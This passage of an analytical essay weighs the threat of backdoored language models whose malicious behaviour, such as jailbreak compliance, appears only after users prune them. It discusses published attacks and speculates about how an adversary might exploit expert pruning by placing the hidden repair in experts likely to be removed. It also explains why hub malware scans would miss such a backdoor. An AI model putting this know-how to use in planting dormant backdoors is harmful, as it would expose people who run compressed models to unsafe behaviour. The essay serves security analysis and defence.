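These changes do not disable the backdoor. A user can still install an old version of the library, prune a model and save it as an ordinary file with many zeros in it. vLLM can run that file, and the malicious behaviour will appear. But the zeros do not make the model faster or reduce its memory use, so the user has little reason to prune it.

### Pruned and quantized models

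Egashira and colleagues give no figures for how many people prune models. Download counts from a hub would not show this either, because they leave out models that users prune on their own machines, and the attack depends on users doing that.

Of the nine techniques in the table for LLM Compressor 0.10, only SparseGPT prunes, and nearly all the others serve quantization. The table reflects what the maintainers consider worth supporting, so it is only indirect evidence of how many models people compress each way. Users can still learn about the older methods elsewhere. A tutorial by DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, explains unstructured pruning, though it wrongly says that the method removes weights at random.

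Poor accuracy may explain the lack of interest in 2:4 sparsity. *SlideSparse*, a paper on running sparse models faster, reports that 2:4 pruning reduces the reasoning accuracy of Qwen3, a more recent model than Qwen2.5, from 54% to 15%. Lighter pruning preserves accuracy but brings no extra speed, because the chips' sparse circuits accept only the 2:4 pattern.

*SlideSparse* proposes a way around this by allowing patterns such as 6:8, in which six of every eight weights survive. The software splits each group of eight into three overlapping groups of four, each of which follows the 2:4 rule, so the chip can process them with its sparse circuits. The researchers built the system into vLLM.

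If 6:8 became popular, it would suit an adversary, because the pruned model would stay useful and pruning at 25% sparsity should still remove most of a small repair set. If high and low scores are scattered at random, a weight at the 5th percentile has about a 4% chance of surviving, because at least two of the other seven weights in its group must score lower. That chance is higher than under 2:4, but most weights in a 5% repair set would rank lower and so be less likely to survive.

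### Expert pruning

REAP and MoNe work on mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to a few of them. The user runs calibration data through the model, and the software scores every expert. REAP then deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer. vLLM's *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Compression with REAP Expert Pruning* gives the score of expert $j$ as

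$$S_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_t g_j(t)\,\lVert f_j(t)\rVert_2$$

where the sum covers the $N_j$ tokens that the router sent to the expert, $f_j(t)$ is the expert's output for token $t$, and $g_j(t)$ is the weight the router gives that output. An expert scores low if it adds little to the layer's output when the router uses it.

The same page reports tests on two models, with 512 chat samples as calibration data and no retraining. Accuracy is for school mathematics problems.

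| Model | Experts removed | Accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 96.7% | 56.9 GiB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% | 95.6% | 43.4 GiB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 96.5% | 29.9 GiB |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | None | 83.3% | 29.9 GiB |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 25% | 66.4% | 23.2 GiB |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 50% | 14.1% | 16.5 GiB |

Removing half of Qwen3's experts nearly halved the file size and left its mathematics scores almost unchanged. Because this saving requires no special chip, users have more reason to prune the model this way than to set scattered weights to zero. Moonlight, whose experts overlap less, lost most of its ability at the same setting.

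Egashira and colleagues attacked only models without experts, so their results don't show whether a backdoor could exploit REAP or MoNe. The conditions look similar, since the scoring methods are public, users supply the calibration data, and the software removes the lowest-scoring experts. An adversary might try to train the malicious behaviour into experts likely to be kept, and the repair that hides it into experts likely to be removed.

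The repair would work only if the router sent the relevant requests to the repaired experts. For a jailbreak, those experts would have to be active mainly on harmful requests, which are rare in ordinary calibration data. MoNe would tend to give such experts low scores, because it averages the router's weight over all tokens and counts zero whenever the router does not pick the expert. If the router picks an expert for 10 of 1,000 tokens, each time with a weight of 0.5, the average is 0.005. REAP averages over only those 10 tokens, so rare use alone does not lower the score.

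MoNe also replaces each expert it removes with a constant, the expert's average output on the calibration data. This could preserve a repair that works the same way on every token, much as SparseGPT's adjustments can, but probably not one that responds only to harmful requests.

Expert pruning could also make a clean model less safe. According to the documentation, the software may remove experts that matter for a topic if the calibration samples leave that topic out. Calibrating on chat samples with few harmful requests could therefore remove experts that the model needs to refuse such requests.

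### Predictable methods and retraining

Users of the older methods made fairly predictable choices. The library offered a short list of algorithms, and Egashira and colleagues note that its default calibration options included C4 and WikiText. But the Wanda software had a setting called OWL that prunes some layers more than others, so an adversary who knew the overall sparsity would not know how heavily the user pruned each layer. The attack should still work if the repair set contains only the lowest-scoring weights, unless a layer is pruned very lightly.

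Most people who download a large model lack the means to retrain it. LLM Compressor's developers have also made retraining less convenient, which helps an adversary who hopes that nobody will do it. They deprecated training in version 0.9, and the documentation now refers users to a separate program, Axolotl, for fine-tuning sparse models.

Developers who release pruned models often retrain them. NVIDIA made its Minitron models by removing whole units from a larger language model and training the smaller model on tens of billions of tokens to reproduce the larger one's output probabilities. This training is a form of distillation, which Tian and colleagues' attack also involves.

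Egashira and colleagues did not test their attacks on a procedure like Minitron's, which removes whole units instead of individual weights and involves far more training than their fine-tuning experiments. The choice of teacher may also matter, because a larger model with a dormant backdoor would still behave well, and distillation would train the pruned model to do the same. This might do little against jailbreaks if the training text contained few harmful requests, since fine-tuning on general instructions did not remove the jailbreak behaviour in the experiments.

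A developer like NVIDIA also publishes the model after pruning it, so a backdoor activated by that pruning would no longer be dormant when other people test the file.

### What hubs and users check

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and unsafe code. The scans also look for hidden commands in model files that use pickle, a storage format that can run such commands when a program opens the file. A pruning-activated backdoor is contained in the model's weights and needs no hidden commands, so these scans would not flag it even if the behaviour were already active.

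The behavioural tests that Tian and colleagues imagined a hub running therefore differ from file scanning. If a hub doesn't run them, the only check on a dormant backdoor is usually the user's own trial of the model or a safety score that someone else has published.

Checks after pruning seem to test mainly what the model can do. vLLM's REAP example reports mathematics scores and file sizes but no refusal rates, so a user who copied its procedure would not notice that a pruned model had begun to answer harmful requests. This is only one example, and it cannot show what most users check. The library also lets a user calibrate once, save the scores and then prune the model to several sizes with little extra computation. A safety test of one size would not cover the others.

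### Real cases

Experiments by Egashira and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues show only that pruning-activated backdoors are possible. Egashira and colleagues report no case of anyone using one against real users.

An absence of reports is not very reassuring, because people are unlikely to notice such a backdoor. A user who sees a pruned model misbehave may blame the pruning, delete the file and never compare it with the unpruned model. But if hardly anyone prunes downloaded models, an adversary would have little reason to build the backdoor, and there may be none to notice.

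### Where the two sides disagree

The danger could still be serious even if the 2025 methods have fallen out of use. The adversary has little more to do after releasing a model, which can stay on a hub for years until a new pruning method becomes popular. Expert pruning already offers large savings without special hardware. The adversary also need not rely on pruning alone, because Zhan and colleagues trained single models to misbehave after many kinds of compression, including quantization. Such a backdoor would affect users who quantize, in addition to any who prune.

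A sceptic can reply that this last argument is mostly about quantization. An adversary who wants many victims would do better to target the compression that people use. The pruning methods for which the attack works best save little on ordinary hardware, and the leading software has dropped support for them. A backdoor prepared for Wanda in 2025 was also not designed for software that deletes whole experts, so leaving the model on a hub does not make the backdoor work with a new method.

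Both sides can agree that people download models from strangers and rarely test them for safety after compression. They disagree about whether many of those people prune the models themselves, using methods an adversary can anticipate. For the methods that Egashira and colleagues attacked, the software's history supports the sceptic's view that few people do this. Users have a stronger motive for expert pruning, but nobody has yet shown that injection and repair would work with it.
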